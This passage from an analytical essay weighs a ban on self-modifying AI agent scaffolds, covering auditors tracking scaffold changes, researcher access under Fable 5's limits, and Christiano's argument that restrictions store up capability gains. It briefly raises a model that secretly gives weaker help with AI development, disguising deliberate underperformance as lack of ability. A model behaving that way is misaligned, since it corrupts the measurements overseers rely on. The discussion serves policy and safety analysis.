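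Two other differences make a ban on scaffolds look harder. The copyright statute identified a forbidden tool by a single function, defeating a technical lock, so it covered the short versions as well as the original. A rule against software that modifies itself has no such clear boundary. The harm is different too. A studio loses money roughly in proportion to the number of copies, so a ruling that halved copying would have prevented about half the losses. If a single self-improving agent in the wrong hands could do most of the damage, halving the number of users might prevent much less of it.

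### What auditors and researchers would lose

A ban could increase risk if it moved scaffold work out of sight. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish an agent that trains its model during use from one that rewrites only its scaffold. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed would catch the first and miss the second. The researchers propose tracking the scaffold, which requires a record of what changed and when.

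Public projects leave records of how these agents work. Claw Code's repository showed, commit by commit, which tools worked and which were placeholders, and the published code of the Darwin Gödel Machine lets outsiders check how it picks its changes. A developer who feared prosecution would do the same work on a private machine and publish nothing. Outside researchers would then know less about what agents with rewritten scaffolds can do, at the same time as the law began to treat those agents as dangerous.

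This objection is weaker for big companies. Claude Code's source was private before it leaked, so a ban on public code would hardly change what outsiders can see of it. A regulator could also require a company to log scaffold changes and show an auditor the log, with or without a ban. The loss would come mostly from open-source developers and universities. It is also unclear how useful the records would be. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their check would produce false alarms, because a scaffold can give an agent new options without leading to lasting gains.

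Researchers might bear most of the burden in other ways too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' worries that Fable 5's limits would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. A model that secretly gave weaker help with AI development would also spoil measurements of how well models rebuild scaffolds, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like a lack of ability. Visible limits avoid that problem but still keep researchers from doing the work.

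Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to Anthropic's exemption from the restriction. According to Goldman, he wrote that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. A ban on self-modifying agents that exempted licensed laboratories would invite the same complaint. Anthropic would presumably answer that other developers might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, which was the concern it gave for the restriction. That answer justifies restricting a careless competitor better than it justifies restricting a university group that publishes its results.

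### Christiano's argument about stored-up gains

Another objection is that holding back work on agents could make later progress more abrupt. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2023, when agents built on language models could do very little. He thought speeding up work on such agents was roughly neutral for safety, or perhaps good.

The argument starts from the fact that companies keep training better models whether or not anyone builds good scaffolds for them. A poor scaffold leaves some of a model's ability unused. If people hold back from improving scaffolds, the unused part can grow with every new model, until someone builds a good scaffold and the whole gain arrives at once. Society then has less time to notice and adapt than if the same gain had come in small steps. In the notation used for agents, the stored gain is

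C(θ, Σ_best) − C(θ, Σ_allowed)

where Σ_allowed is the best scaffold that people may use under the restriction. To take invented scores, suppose four successive models reach 40%, 45%, 50% and 55% in the allowed scaffold, and would have reached 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% in the best one. The stored gain grows from 5 points to 35. Without the restriction, nobody would have seen a jump of more than 15 points between models. With it, the last model jumps 35 points on the day the restriction fails.

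Gaps of that size do occur, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Christiano's second reason was that agents built from a model and a scaffold tend to work in steps that people can read. He also thought that publishing what agents could and couldn't do reduced risk, even if it drew more investment into the field. He thought the same about publishing some details of agent design, because they are hard to separate from test results.

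Some of the people who replied agreed about publishing test results but doubted the rest. One objection was that progress would come mainly from training models on complicated tasks from start to finish, and much less from scaffolds that divide a job into readable steps. If so, restricting scaffolds would cause little unused capability to build up, and the readable steps may disappear anyway. Developments since 2023 partly support this objection, at least for programming. Companies now train models to work as agents, and strong models gain little from an elaborate scaffold when programming, so the capability that could build up under a restriction looks fairly small.

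If a ban on scaffolds led developers to train the same behaviour into the weights, an auditor would have a harder time finding it there than in a folder of code. From Christiano's point of view, that is a drawback of training.

Another reply disputed the value of early warning, arguing that nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they were discovered. It would therefore be better to put hard limits on the technology immediately than to let it develop gradually in public. This disagreement is more about institutions than scaffolds. Gradual progress helps if governments and companies would use the warnings, and a delay helps if someone would use the extra time to build safeguards. Without either kind of preparation, a ban would postpone a gain in capabilities that would then arrive all at once, with the world no better prepared.

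The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a ban would be futile. If everyone can rebuild a banned scaffold in a few days and does so, no unused ability builds up. If a large gain does build up, the ban must have kept good scaffolds from many people for a long time, so it wasn't futile. Both objections can hold only if some people obey and others don't. Universities and open-source developers would stop while a few private groups carried on, and the unused gain would build up only among those who obeyed. The public might first learn of the gain from what one of the private groups did with it.
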